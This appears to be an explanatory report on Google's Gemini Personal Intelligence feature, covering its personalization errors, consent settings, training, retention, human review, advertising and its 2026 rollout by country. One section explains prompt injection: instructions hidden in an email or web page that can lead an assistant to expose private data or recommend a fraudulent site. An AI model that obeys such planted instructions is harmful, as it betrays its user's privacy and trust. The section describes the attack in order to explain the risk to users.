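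Three tests measured whether models leave out personal facts that are unnecessary or unwelcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 57% with the full history and about 70% with the notes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 75% to 71%. Condensing the data may help Google, whose app switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, even though it hurts other models. Another test gave models a task that required a personal fact the user had never disclosed, which a model might invent. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47% with the full history and 72% with the notes. A similar error is one possible explanation for the wrong flight to Tokyo.

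Jiang and colleagues also measured reliance on outdated preferences. GPT-5.5 used an expired preference in 51% of cases when it relied on dense retrieval from a store of facts, compared with 26% when it used its own notes. Dense retrieval is likely to find an expired fact because the fact can still match the topic of a request. It is unknown whether Google's engine also checks the age of what it finds.

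#### Do people prefer the personalized answer?

Google has not published a comparison of personalized and ordinary answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to one. The researchers recruited 87 people, who supplied past requests and personal memories from their ChatGPT accounts, along with recent events in their lives. A model answered each request twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none. Participants saw the two answers side by side, labelled A and B, and chose the one they would rather receive. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

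With ordinary instructions to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%. When the researchers told the models to personalize as much as possible, the plain answer won by 49% to 35%. The models differed greatly under the ordinary instructions:

| Model | Preferred without memories | Preferred with memories | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
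| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |

This is the most troubling result for Google, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the "Pro" option in the app when the April expansion began. But it doesn't mean that most users would be better off without Personal Intelligence. From each person's 100 requests, the researchers picked the 15 where memories changed the answer most, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. The memories didn't come from mail or photos, and Google didn't write the model's instructions. People's choices were also somewhat unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

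The study also compared people's choices with those of AI judges, which developers often use because they are cheaper. When people had a clear preference between two answers, they chose the personalized one 45% of the time, while two AI judges that could see the memories chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A company that tuned its assistant with such judges could make it over-personalize without noticing. Google hasn't disclosed how it evaluates Personal Intelligence, except to say it is addressing the known faults through internal testing and model tuning.

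### What the correction tools can reach

The most direct remedy is to correct Gemini in the chat. A user can write "I don't like golf", and Gemini can revise its answer. This suits wrong inferences and outdated data, where the user knows something that is missing from the records. A person who has divorced can say so instead of deleting years of email. But Google lists overlooked corrections among the known faults, so the user may have to repeat them. A standing instruction in the settings might last longer, but the user would have to foresee which facts will matter.

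Users can also have Gemini answer again without personalization. This works well against over-personalization, since a chicken recipe doesn't need to mention the book fair. It also removes mistaken personal facts from the answer. It can't help with requests that depend on personal data, such as the Tokyo flight number, and it wouldn't have fixed the cafés and shops that Gemini got wrong for Johnson.

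Temporary chats don't use personalization, so they are useful when someone knows in advance that they want a general answer, such as when shopping for a friend. People who get irrelevant details in most answers, as Caswell did, will probably find it easier to turn the feature off.

Disconnecting a service can permanently remove one source of error. If a family shares a YouTube account, leaving YouTube unconnected would stop Gemini from mistaking the children's cartoons in the viewing history for a parent's taste. Gmail is harder to give up because it contains the hotel bookings that make the feature useful as well as the misleading receipts. Users can separately control whether Gemini draws on past chats, which is the setting relevant to Caswell's complaint.

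These tools do little about incomplete retrieval. Users first have to notice that something is missing. They can then ask again and name the service, the sender or the month, which amounts to directing the search themselves, as they did with Bard.

Finally, Google asks users to give bad answers a "thumbs down". In principle this could help with all three causes, because Google can change the engine and the model, while users can only work around them. But the feedback doesn't correct the answer the user already has, and it will overrepresent mistakes that users notice. For example, they will complain about an itinerary full of coffee shops but may give a thumbs up to a summary of last month that omits half of it.

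## What users agree to: consent, training and security

Google uses a card in the Gemini app to invite eligible users to turn on Personal Intelligence. A person who taps "Get started" can connect all the available services at once, only some of them, or none.

Besides the card, Google required several other settings in March 2026, most of which belong to other products. To connect Gmail, a person has to let Google use Workspace data for "smart features" elsewhere. Gemini can use Search and YouTube data only if Google is saving the person's activity on those services. For Photos, the person has to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by who appears in them, identify their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations. Someone who turned these settings off years ago for privacy reasons has to turn them back on first. Everyone must also leave on Keep Activity, which saves their chats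 with Gemini and lets Google train its models on them.

People who had connected services before January 2026 have to choose again. Woodward had written that their old connections would last until they began to set up the new feature, but by March Google was telling users who found those connections switched off that it had reset them at the launch.

Once a person opts in, Gemini has permission to use their personal data in every new chat, though it doesn't do so in every answer. The user can turn Personal Intelligence off for one chat from the Tools menu, and it stays off if they return to that chat later. Gemini may still use that chat to personalize others. Only a temporary chat is neither personalized nor used to personalize other chats.

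The permission also covers any data later added to a connected app, as Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* warned in November. By then, the Google Workspace switch alone covered ten named services, including Chat and Meet.

Users disconnect a service by turning off its switch in Connected Apps. Gemini then stops using the service, but past chats still contain whatever it found there. To stop Gemini from using a fact, users have to disconnect the service that holds it and delete every chat that mentions it. If they delete only the email that contained the fact, Gemini's answers may take days to change.

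### Repeated invitations

Users who decline Personal Intelligence may be asked again, and Gemini may still personalize their answers. In Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*, Brady Snyder reports being invited several times, on different devices, in the weeks after the January launch. The pop-up offered "Get started" and "Not now". Snyder declined, then found that Gemini was still using past chats to personalize answers. Google had turned that setting on by default in 2025 and later grouped it under the Personal Intelligence name, with its own switch.

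We can't tell from one writer's experience how often Google repeats the invitation. But anyone can check the default setting for past chats. Because of that default, a person who has pressed "Not now" has refused only part of what Google now calls Personal Intelligence.

Two weeks after the April expansion, Ars Technica's *The hidden cost of Google's AI defaults and the illusion of choice* (2026) criticized how Google sets up its AI products in general. It quoted Marie Potel of Fair Patterns, a startup that builds tools to detect manipulative design. According to a summary by Neuronfeed, Potel argued that Google's intentions matter less than whether the design respects what users want to do. Ars Technica also checked the main activity page of several Google accounts, where people manage Maps and Search, and found no link to Gemini's privacy controls. A Google representative replied that the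 link should have been there.

Some complaints about consent concern the Gemini features inside Gmail, which are a different product. In September, Weinstein (2026), in *Google's utterly evil Gemini spying on Gmail users*, reported hearing repeatedly from people who insisted they had never turned these features on. Google turns several of them on by default, so these reports are not evidence that it connected anyone's mailbox to the Gemini app without asking. They do suggest that many people can't tell which Gemini they have agreed to, and the two have quite different terms.

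### What Google trains on

Woodward promises in his launch post that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". Google trains on "limited info, like specific prompts in Gemini and the model's responses". In the tyre shop example, Google would not train on the photo of the number plate, but could train on Woodward's question and Gemini's reply after filtering them. Woodward explains that Google wants its models to learn to find a plate number when asked, without learning the number itself.

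In the paper Google published with that post, Venkatachary adds a third kind of material, the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help Gemini answer. On its help page, which has the fullest wording, Google also listed generated media and information about how its models produced their responses, as of June. It added that when an email or file is brief or particularly relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file".

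These statements are compatible only because of the word "directly". Google rules out feeding a whole inbox into training, but not training on the complete text of an email that Gemini used to answer a question.

Snyder wrote in Android Central that Google trains only on prompts and not on personal information from connected apps, which is a stronger promise than Google made in its own paper. PC Gamer was more sceptical, remarking that "no inbox is really an island" and quoting the help page.

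#### One email

Suppose a user's sister, Ana, emails, "Biopsy was clear! Can you collect me from St Mary's at 3 on Thursday?" The user later asks Gemini what is happening on Thursday, and Gemini finds the email.

| Material | In this example | Could Google train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What's happening on Thursday?" | Yes |
| Excerpt | "collect me from St Mary's at 3" | Yes |
| Summary | A note about the lift, or the entire email, since it is so short | Yes |
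| Inference | Ana is a close relative and has had a medical test | Yes |
| Response | "You're collecting Ana from St Mary's at 3" | Yes |
| Emails that Gemini did not use | The rest of the inbox | No |

Every "yes" depends on Keep Activity being on, which Gemini requires to use the mailbox. Google could train on these conversations, but it does not disclose what share it uses.

Before training, Google takes steps to "reduce personal information" in the conversation or applies a technique such as differential privacy. A filter for personal information might replace Ana's name and the hospital's with neutral labels. A model trained on the rest would still learn how to answer a question about Thursday, which is the result Woodward describes.

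Filters find names and long numbers more easily than descriptions. If Ana had written "as the only vet in the village, I can't be away long", a filter could remove her name but leave that sentence, which would identify her to anyone who lives there. Google promises only to reduce personal information, and it makes an exception for work on abuse or harm. It publishes no error rate. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review* that automated filters routinely miss reservation codes and account numbers, but this claim rests on a single software repository and needs better evidence.

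#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation, usually by adding random noise. In the basic definition, a training procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If the record is Ana's message, including it can make any given outcome at most e^ε times as likely as leaving it out. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so someone studying the finished model could learn almost nothing about whether her message was in the data. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the formal guarantee is almost worthless, though the technique may still protect people in practice.

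Google does not state its ε or specify what counts as a record, though the strength of the protection depends on both. If a record is a single chat, a person whose illness comes up in fifty chats has much weaker protection than the formula suggests. Google also presents differential privacy as an alternative to reducing personal information, so users can't assume that Google does both. In the parallel terms for AI Mode in April, Google mentioned only reducing personal information.

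#### The same email inside Gmail

Google applies stricter rules to the Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs. According to Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, these features don't use a person's content to train generative models, and don't store prompts or outputs without permission. Google was describing these features when it answered privacy concerns with the phrase "your inbox is your business", quoted in eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail*.

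That assurance does not cover the Gemini app. Once data passes from Gmail to the app, the app's terms apply and Google may use the data for training. A user who asks about Ana's message in Gmail therefore accepts different terms from one who asks in the Gemini app.

### The setting that stops training

Keep Activity is on by default for adults with personal accounts. If a user turns it off, Google stops training on that person's future chats, unless they send feedback. But in March, Google made all of Personal Intelligence unavailable to anyone with Keep Activity off, and in late October its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) still listed Google Workspace among the services that Gemini can't access when the setting is off. Google doesn't train on temporary chats either, but they aren't personalized.

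A person can't have Gemini tailor its answers to their email and also refuse to let Google train on the results. This limits users more than any ambiguity in the word "directly". Google responds, correctly, that people can use Gemini without connecting other services. It also argues that this training makes answers more relevant and helpful. Teaching a model to leave coffee shops out of an itinerary would be hard without examples of personalized answers, but Google could get those examples from volunteers and let everyone else use the feature without contributing.

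Paying for Gemini does not change this. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), from the community-run site anoni.net, found no distinction between paid and free plans in Google's help pages. Businesses and schools get different terms, but their accounts can't use Personal Intelligence.

When users turn Keep Activity off and later turn it back on, Gemini regains access to the services they had connected before, so they should check their connections.

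### How long Google keeps the data

The retention periods in October were the same as those that Google gave in early May, three weeks after the expansion.

| Data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats saved with Keep Activity on | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion |
| Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| Chats that human reviewers have seen | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
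| Feedback and the chats that go with it | Up to three years |
| Some records, such as how often a person uses Gemini | Until the person deletes their Google Account |

These retention periods weaken Woodward's argument that the feature is good for privacy because the data "already lives at Google". The original email is already there, but when Gemini uses it in an answer, the details enter a saved chat with its own retention period. Deleting the email or disconnecting Gmail doesn't remove that chat, and Google can still train on it. If the user deletes the chat, Google stops using it for future improvements unless a reviewer has already seen it. Google does not offer to undo past training.

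### Human review

Google employees and contractors read some conversations, including data from connected services. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google does not say how many conversations they read.

Reviewers can see prompts, responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini drew from emails and files. As with training, a summary may include the whole email. Google treats photos more strictly. Reviewers can see summaries and inferences based on a photo library, and media generated from it, but they see the photos themselves only in cases of abuse or harm, or when the user sends feedback.

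Before contractors review a conversation, Google disconnects it from the user's account and reduces the personal information in it. Some personal information may remain. If the filter missed Ana's name, for example, a reviewer would read that Ana had a biopsy without knowing whose inbox the message came from. Users can't delete reviewed chats because Google no longer links them to an account.

When Google first connected its chatbot to Gmail in 2023, it promised that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs or Drive. O'Shei accuses Google of quietly reversing that promise for personal accounts. Google's terms confirm the reversal, but it happened well before O'Shei's November article. The April terms for AI Mode and the June terms for the Gemini app already allowed human review. Google now advises users not to connect services that contain confidential information "that you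 wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

Sending feedback can expose more of a user's data to review. If a user gives an answer a thumbs down, specially trained teams may review the conversation, including any personal content in it, and may also look at some of the user's Gmail inbox or Photos library. If Keep Activity is off, the feedback also includes the previous 24 hours of chats. This is awkward for users, because Google relies on the thumbs down to learn about errors, and the errors most worth reporting often involve private facts.

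When a user turns off Keep Activity, Google stops routinely reviewing their future chats to improve its products. Reviewers may still read chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

### Advertising

Google does not use Gemini app chats to show ads, and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. In December 2025, after reports that Google had discussed such ads with advertisers, vice-president Dan Taylor said the app had none and that there were "no current plans to change that", according to PPC Land.

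The position on ads in Search changed on 16 October 2026. Google had stated in its privacy policy, without exception, that it did not personalize ads using content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. Ghedin (2026) pointed out in *Blink and you missed it* that Google added an exception to that sentence for people who choose to share this content with another Google product that personalizes its advertising. Google gives Personal Intelligence as the example, according to anoni.net's guide, *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026). The change does not affect people who have connected nothing.

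Critics disagree on how far the exception goes. Ghedin believes that sharing anything with either Gemini or AI Mode makes it "fair game" for advertising, and suspects that Google kept the wording vague on purpose. The Chinese edition of anoni.net's guide, *Google 隱私權政策裡 Gmail 與相簿資料的廣告例外* (2026), gives a narrower interpretation. In the policy, Google says users can give both Search and the Gemini app access to their mail and photos, but names only Search as a service that may use the data to personalize ads.

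The narrower reading fits better with Google's privacy notice for Gemini, which ten days after the change still ruled out using chats for ads. Some doubt remains because Gemini passes data to other Google services when it relies on them, and the general privacy policy governs how those services use it.

In response to the criticism, Google told Ars Technica that connecting these services is optional and that it does not base ads directly on a person's inbox or photo library. The word "directly" limits this promise, as it does the one about training. Google acknowledges in its help for Search that its systems may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from mail and photos to show ads. For example, Search could infer from a hotel booking that someone is going to Lisbon in May and show them ads for luggage, without an advertiser seeing the email. Google also says that it does not personalize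 ads by sensitive categories such as race, religion, sexual orientation or health.

Sood (2026) argues in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that people who are happy for Google to answer questions from their email may not want it to use their email to choose ads. Search has no switch that lets users allow one use and refuse the other when they connect their apps. Users can disconnect Workspace and Photos from Search in the personalization settings of their Google Account, which are separate from the Connected Apps settings in Gemini. Sood notes that data already saved in the Search history may remain.

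### Sensitive data

Google warns that the data Gemini uses may concern race, religion, health or confidential matters. Google has a safeguard against Gemini making unprompted assumptions about these subjects, but it limits only what Gemini brings up in an answer and doesn't stop it from retrieving a sensitive email. Gemini may also personalize answers using sensitive facts the user mentioned in earlier chats.

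Combining harmless records can reveal sensitive information that no single record contains. Depending on the user's settings, Google uses Photos to infer interests, relationships and places visited, partly by linking the user's face to times and locations. Weekly photos outside a clinic could reveal a course of treatment that no email mentions. By November, users could also connect Google Wallet, which gives Gemini access to payment methods and information from linked financial accounts.

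Google's main advice is not to connect a service that contains personal or confidential information the user would not want used in training. Following this advice would rule out Gmail for nearly everyone, since most mailboxes contain something like a payslip or a letter from a doctor. Connected Apps has a single switch for all of Workspace, so users can't exclude one sender or folder. They can avoid asking Gemini about a subject, but it may still retrieve a related email when answering a different question.

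### People who never agreed

Ana did not turn on Personal Intelligence and may not use Gemini at all, but her message can still pass through every stage in the example because the person who received it decides whether to turn the feature on. Google discloses that it collects information about people other than the user. It promises "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world", and the data it lists includes contacts' phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. Face Groups sorts pictures of friends and children as well as the account holder.

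People have always been free to show others the letters they receive, and an email assistant would be useless if it couldn't read messages from other people. Users can also give a chatbot other people's details without connecting anything. Snyder, who kept Personal Intelligence off, had already told Gemini a girlfriend's name and phone number. But Snyder chose to share two facts about one person, while someone who connects a mailbox hands over what hundreds of people have written over many years and lets the software select from it. Training and human review go further, since neither is needed to answer the user's question.

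Google asks users to get permission before recording people in a Live conversation or using their faces or voices in Gemini. A similar rule for a mailbox would require users to write to everyone who had ever emailed them, and nobody would do this. Google's privacy notice also explains that some laws, including the European Union's, let people object to the use of their data or have inaccurate answers about them corrected. These rights are of little help to Ana, because she never sees the answers Gemini gives her sibling and can't know that one is wrong.

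### Prompt injection

An assistant that works with email has to process text from strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page, hoping the assistant will follow them instead of its user's. The risk exists because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as text in the same context window. Developers train models to treat retrieved material only as information, but the structure of the window does not guarantee that models will do so.

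A successful attack could expose private information or distort an answer, for example by making the assistant recommend a fraudulent website. Personal Intelligence increases the risk because it gives the assistant access to more private data and lets the software choose which emails to retrieve. The user doesn't know in advance which ones it will choose, and anyone with the user's address can send an email that it might retrieve.

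Venkatachary devotes one sentence to prompt injection, saying that Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections" and has improved its protection against misuse through cyberattacks. The paper does not describe the defences or report how many test attacks they stopped. It covers encryption in slightly more detail. Google encrypts stored data and data moving between its systems. This protects against a thief who copies a disk or taps a cable, but it can't stop prompt injection, because Gemini has to work with the decrypted text.

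Google's warnings to users grew stronger during the year. In May, Google told users in its privacy notice to monitor Gemini's web browsing and interrupt it if necessary. By October, when Gemini could do more for users, Google was also warning that Gemini might make purchases or share data with third parties "unexpectedly". Google presents such actions as mistakes and does not mention attacks, but a hidden instruction that got past its defences could have the same effects. Disconnecting Google Workspace would keep Gemini from retrieving a malicious email for a personalized answer, but Gemini would also lose access to the bookings and receipts that make those answers useful.

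## 14 April 2026: who got access and who did not

Until the middle of April, only people in the United States could accept these terms. On Tuesday 14 April 2026, Google opened Personal Intelligence to people in most other countries who paid for AI Plus, AI Pro or AI Ultra. As before, it worked on the web, Android and iOS.

Google's release notes for the Gemini app list the January launch and a new Gemini app for Mac on 15 April, but not this expansion. The details come from Google's regional announcements, its statements to journalists, and a footnote it published ten days later. These sources agree on the plans and the timing, but not on which countries Google left out.

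### What changed on the day

Google now included AI Plus, its cheapest plan, which it had left out in January. This mattered most in low- and middle-income countries, where Google had first sold the plan. By October 2025 the plan was on sale in 77 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Nepal, according to The Tech Outlook's *Google AI Plus plan expanded to 36 more countries*. In Brazil it cost R$24.99 a month, less than $5.

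In March, Google required users to set Gemini to English and chat with it in English. From 14 April, the feature worked in every language Gemini supports, according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. By 20 May, Google's *Gemini Drops* page carried the news in Marathi, a language of western India.

How well the feature works in these languages is unclear, because Google had published no accuracy figures even for English. Many people outside the United States get mail in one language and chat in another. A user in Manila might ask in Tagalog about a hotel booking that was confirmed by an email in English. Dense retrieval can in principle match the question to the email, if Google trained the embedding model on both languages.

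Family relationships may be harder for Gemini, which sometimes misread them even in English. In Malaysia and the Philippines, people often call older acquaintances "uncle" or "tita" (aunt), so Gemini could easily mistake an acquaintance in an email for a relative.

Google switched the feature on gradually, though faster than in January, when it allowed a week to reach American subscribers. In Malaysia, it planned to reach eligible subscribers "over the course of the day". Google was still describing the feature as "rolling out" in late November, so that phrase does not indicate when a particular person got it.

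Some eligible subscribers may have got only part of the feature. In March, Google warned that people in some regions could not connect Google Photos to Gemini, but the warning did not list the regions. Subscribers in those regions could still connect Gmail.

Free users did not get access at launch. Press reports treated their access in the coming weeks as a firm promise, but in its Malaysian and Arab announcements Google said only that this was its aim. Six weeks later, Google's product page still listed a subscription as a requirement.

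### What Google told each market

Google wrote one announcement for the whole Arab world and told The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that every Arab country except Syria would get the feature. Najeeb Jarrar, Google's product and marketing director for the Middle East and Africa, told the paper that the feature would give Arabic speakers "and beyond" a more personalized experience. Arabic was the only local element. Google gave a book recommendation and a travel itinerary as examples but didn't name a book or destination.

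Google's announcement for the Arab region repeated the January assurances about privacy and user control, but left out its January disclosures that it trains models on prompts and responses and that Gemini can over-personalize its answers and misread relationships. The launch-day reports in The National and Arab News' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026) also omitted these points. Nothing suggests that users in the region agreed to different terms, but they would have had to look elsewhere to learn about the drawbacks.

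In Malaysia, by contrast, Google kept the January passages on training and mistakes, including the story of the parent who seems to love golf. It replaced the tyre shop with a school holiday in Penang. When the user asks, "what are my travel plans for Penang?", Gemini arranges the bookings from Gmail into a timeline. It also finds two images in Google Photos, a screenshot of a map to a café in George Town and a picture of a possible souvenir, and uses a YouTube video the user watched to suggest somewhere to eat *nasi kandar* (rice with a choice of curries).

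This example suits its audience better than the tyre shop one, but it is weaker evidence because Google asks Malaysians to "imagine" the trip, whereas Woodward described a real errand. The imagined answer also goes beyond the user's question about travel plans by including a souvenir and a restaurant, which some travellers would enjoy and others would call over-personalization.

Google also adapted Woodward's explanation of training to the same story, replacing the number plate with the user's booking details.

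The Philippine launch was closer to the American original. Mindanao Times printed what appears to be Google's press text, with the privacy wording almost unchanged from January. Philstar Tech's *Google enables app-syncing for Gemini to create ‘tailored’ responses* (2026) described a trip planned from past bookings, photos and saved places, without a Philippine destination. It also repeated Google's warning that Gemini could make wrong assumptions about a user's interests. On 17 April, Daily Tribune's *Gemini gets personal* confirmed that paying subscribers would get access first.

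Journalists dropped some of the qualifications about training when they shortened Google's statements. Philstar Tech reported that Gemini does not directly train on private data from Gmail or Photos, but did not mention the training on prompts and responses. Thurrott also dropped the word "directly", on which Google's promise depends, and wrote that Google does not train its models with readers' Gmail or Photos.

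Allison (2026) reported the Indian launch on 14 April in *Google expands Gemini’s Personal Intelligence to India*. Allison described availability as limited and wrote that Google planned to add more countries over time, although the company was opening the feature to most of the world that day. A day later, Business Today's *Google's Personal Intelligence rolls out to Gemini app in India* (2026) stressed that users had to opt in and repeated Google's argument that their data was already on its systems.

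Canadian subscribers to all three plans also got access, according to WiFi HiFi, a Canadian technology magazine. Japanese subscribers were probably eligible from April too, though the evidence is less direct. GMX reported that AI Plus was on sale in Japan by January, and Google never listed the country among its exceptions.

### The countries Google left out

Android Authority and Thurrott both reported on launch day that the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were excluded. Thurrott said they were excluded "for now" but gave no date for a European release.

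Google gave a longer list of excluded countries on 24 April in *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in April's Gemini Drop* (2026), a monthly round-up of news about the app. It announced in the main text that Personal Intelligence was "going global", but in a footnote it excluded South Korea, Australia and Nigeria as well as the EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The three additional countries have roughly 300 million people, more than half as many as the European countries on the list.

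Google may have excluded these three from the start without making that clear to reporters, or it may have decided to exclude them after the announcement. The first seems more likely because the footnote describes the same release, but the launch-day reports aren't enough to confirm this.

Personal Intelligence was not available in Nigeria, South Korea or Australia, even though Google already sold AI Plus there, a plan that included it in most other countries. Google was selling AI Plus in Nigeria by October 2025 and in South Korea and Australia by January 2026, so a lack of subscriptions does not explain the gaps.

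The "worldwide" release was also limited to places where Google sells its AI plans. Google sold AI Pro in 150 countries and territories in May 2025, according to its release notes, and later in 2026 it said it sold AI Plus in more than 160. The April footnote excludes 35 countries, counting each member of the EEA. If Google sold plans in all 35, subscribers could use the feature in roughly 115 to 125 countries and territories.

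#### South Korea and Australia

By 26 May, Google's product page no longer listed South Korea and Australia as exceptions, only the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. South Korean and Australian subscribers therefore probably gained access between 24 April and 26 May.

The exact day the exclusion ended is unknown. Google might have updated the product page some time after switching the feature on, or before every subscriber had it. Google did not explain the exclusion in the footnote, or why it ended on the product page. A delay of about six weeks at most suggests an obstacle that Google could clear quickly, such as an unfinished legal review or local technical work, but this is a guess.

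#### Nigeria

Google still excluded Nigeria in early September, and again on the product page in late November, more than seven months after the expansion. It gave no reason either time.

Language is unlikely to explain Nigeria's exclusion, because English is the country's official language and Personal Intelligence had worked in English since January. Nigeria has had a general data protection law since 2023, but Kenya and South Africa also have such laws, and Google never listed either as an exception. The cause could be specific to Nigeria, such as a particular legal requirement or a dispute with a regulator, but Google's statements about the feature contain no evidence of this.

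#### Syria

Syria's status is less clear. Google told The National that Syria was an exception, but did not list it as one in the April footnote or on the product page. Syrians are eligible if those lists are taken literally.

The footnote may have left out Syria because it concerned people who subscribe to a Google AI plan, and Google sold no plan there. The Tech Outlook's October 2025 list of AI Plus countries did omit Syria, but it also omitted Libya and Sudan, which Google later included in its statement to The National. Google also began selling the plan in many more countries before April.

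This explanation also became weaker by late November, when Google's product page no longer listed a subscription requirement. Syria's absence from the exceptions would then make sense only if the Gemini app itself was unavailable there or the list was incomplete. The US government lifted most of its sanctions on Syria in 2025, so they are a less obvious reason for withholding the service than they once would have been. Google gave The National no reason, and it is unclear whether Syrians have gained access since.

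The table shows when each place got the feature, as far as the evidence allows. "All three" means AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra.

| Place | Date of access | Eligible plans at first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the world | From 14 April 2026 | All three | Android Authority, Thurrott |
| Arab countries except Syria | From 14 April | All three | Google, The National |
| India | From 14 April | All three, under the worldwide terms | Allison, Thurrott |
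| Philippines | By 15 April | Paid plans | Philstar Tech |
| Malaysia | With the April expansion; exact day unclear | All three | Google |
| Canada | With the April expansion; exact day unclear | All three | WiFi HiFi |
| Japan | Probably from 14 April | All three, under the worldwide terms | Thurrott, Google |
| South Korea and Australia | Probably between 24 April and 26 May | Paid plans | Google, Google |
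| Nigeria | No access by late November | None | Google |
| Syria | No access at the April launch; later position unknown | None | The National |
| EEA, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | No access by late November | None | Google |

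## From paying subscribers to free users, March to December 2026

Google announced Personal Intelligence for free users in the United States before promising it to free users around the world. Woodward said in January that Google was starting with a limited group in order to learn, and would add the free tier and more countries later. On 17 March, about two months after the January launch, Google announced the feature for Americans without a subscription in AI Mode, the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, a browser panel where people can ask about the page they are reading.

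Anyone in the United States could turn the feature on in AI Mode that day, but Google was only starting to release it to free users of the app and the browser. 9to5Google reported that "Personal Intelligence" would appear in their account menu once they had it. Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users* reported that other countries would follow the United States. Google had therefore mentioned an international release a month before it began, though Engadget did not report that subscribers would again get access first.

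One of Google's examples in March was finding a bag to match new shoes, including metal fittings to suit a gold pair. In another, Gemini finds a device's exact model on a receipt and helps to fix it. In a third, it suggests where to eat during a layover, based on the traveller's tastes, the two gates and the walking time between them. Free Gmail accounts hold receipts and boarding passes just as subscribers' accounts do, so Gemini could use the same kinds of data for free users.

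### Free users outside the United States

Local press also reported Google's April promise to free users. Business Today covered it for India, and *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence is now rolling out globally*, an article from the Gulf's technology press, repeated it on 15 April. Business Today named only AI Pro and AI Ultra as the first plans in India, although the worldwide terms also included AI Plus.

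Google apparently never announced when it kept this promise. Its release notes for the Gemini app up to 29 July have no entry about free users abroad, but this proves little, because they also leave out the American free launch and the April expansion. By summer, the Japanese edition of *Gemini Drop*, Google's running list of new features, included connecting Google apps to Gemini but had no separate item about free users.

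Google probably opened the feature to free users in most of the world between late May and August. The best evidence is the list of requirements on its product pages. On 26 May, six weeks after the promise, the list still included a subscription. By August, Google's Canadian page no longer mentioned one and required users to be over 18 and have a personal account. Google's main page listed the same requirements in late November.

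There are two reasons for caution. Google offered the feature to "eligible users", which could cover a condition it did not state, though it had listed the subscription explicitly before. Companies also update their web pages late, so some free users may have had access in May while the page still listed a subscription as a requirement. If the May page was accurate, Google was slower than it had suggested to Android Authority, since six weeks is a generous reading of "the next few weeks".

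Some subscribers who got access in April were not paying for their plans. In October 2025, Google and Reliance, the Indian conglomerate that owns the mobile network Jio, began offering AI Pro to millions of Jio customers at no extra cost for 18 months. Customers who accepted then would still have had the plan when Personal Intelligence reached India. Google had also offered a free year of AI Pro to adult students in Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, South Korea and the United States who signed up by early October 2025. Students in Indonesia who did so could presumably use the feature from the start of the April expansion.

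### AI Mode skips the paid stage

Google introduced Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in January, shortly after the Gemini app launch, for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. At first they could connect only Gmail and Google Photos, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. When the company dropped the subscription requirement for Americans in March, some paying subscribers in other countries felt overlooked. One asked Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, whether the company had forgotten them. Fox replied, "Working on it, stay tuned." Search Engine Roundtable, which reported the reply in *Google "Working" On Expanding AI Mode Personal Intelligence Globally* (2026), assumed that he meant a release for paying users.

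Google instead opened the AI Mode version to free users and subscribers at the same time. On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, Google I/O, it announced that this version would expand to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required. Google Calendar would soon join Gmail and Photos as a source, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026).

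For at least a week, Google's published rules let someone in Manila without a subscription connect Gmail to AI Mode, but required a paid plan to connect it to the Gemini app. The two products also have separate settings. To connect Gmail to AI Mode, a user opens their profile in Search and selects "Search personalization", then "Connected Content Apps", as Engadget described in March.

| Who | Gemini app | AI Mode |
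|---|---|---|
| US subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra | From 14 January 2026 | Later in January |
| All eligible US users | Gradually from 17 March | 17 March |
| Subscribers in most other countries | From 14 April | From 19 May |
| Free users in most other countries | Probably between late May and August | From 19 May |

The international release in Chrome is harder to date. Diaz (2026), in *Gemini in Chrome is on the way*, reported on 10 June that Google was bringing the browser assistant to more countries. Personal Intelligence in Chrome depends on that assistant, but the report doesn't establish that the two arrived together.

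#### Europe and Nigeria in AI Mode

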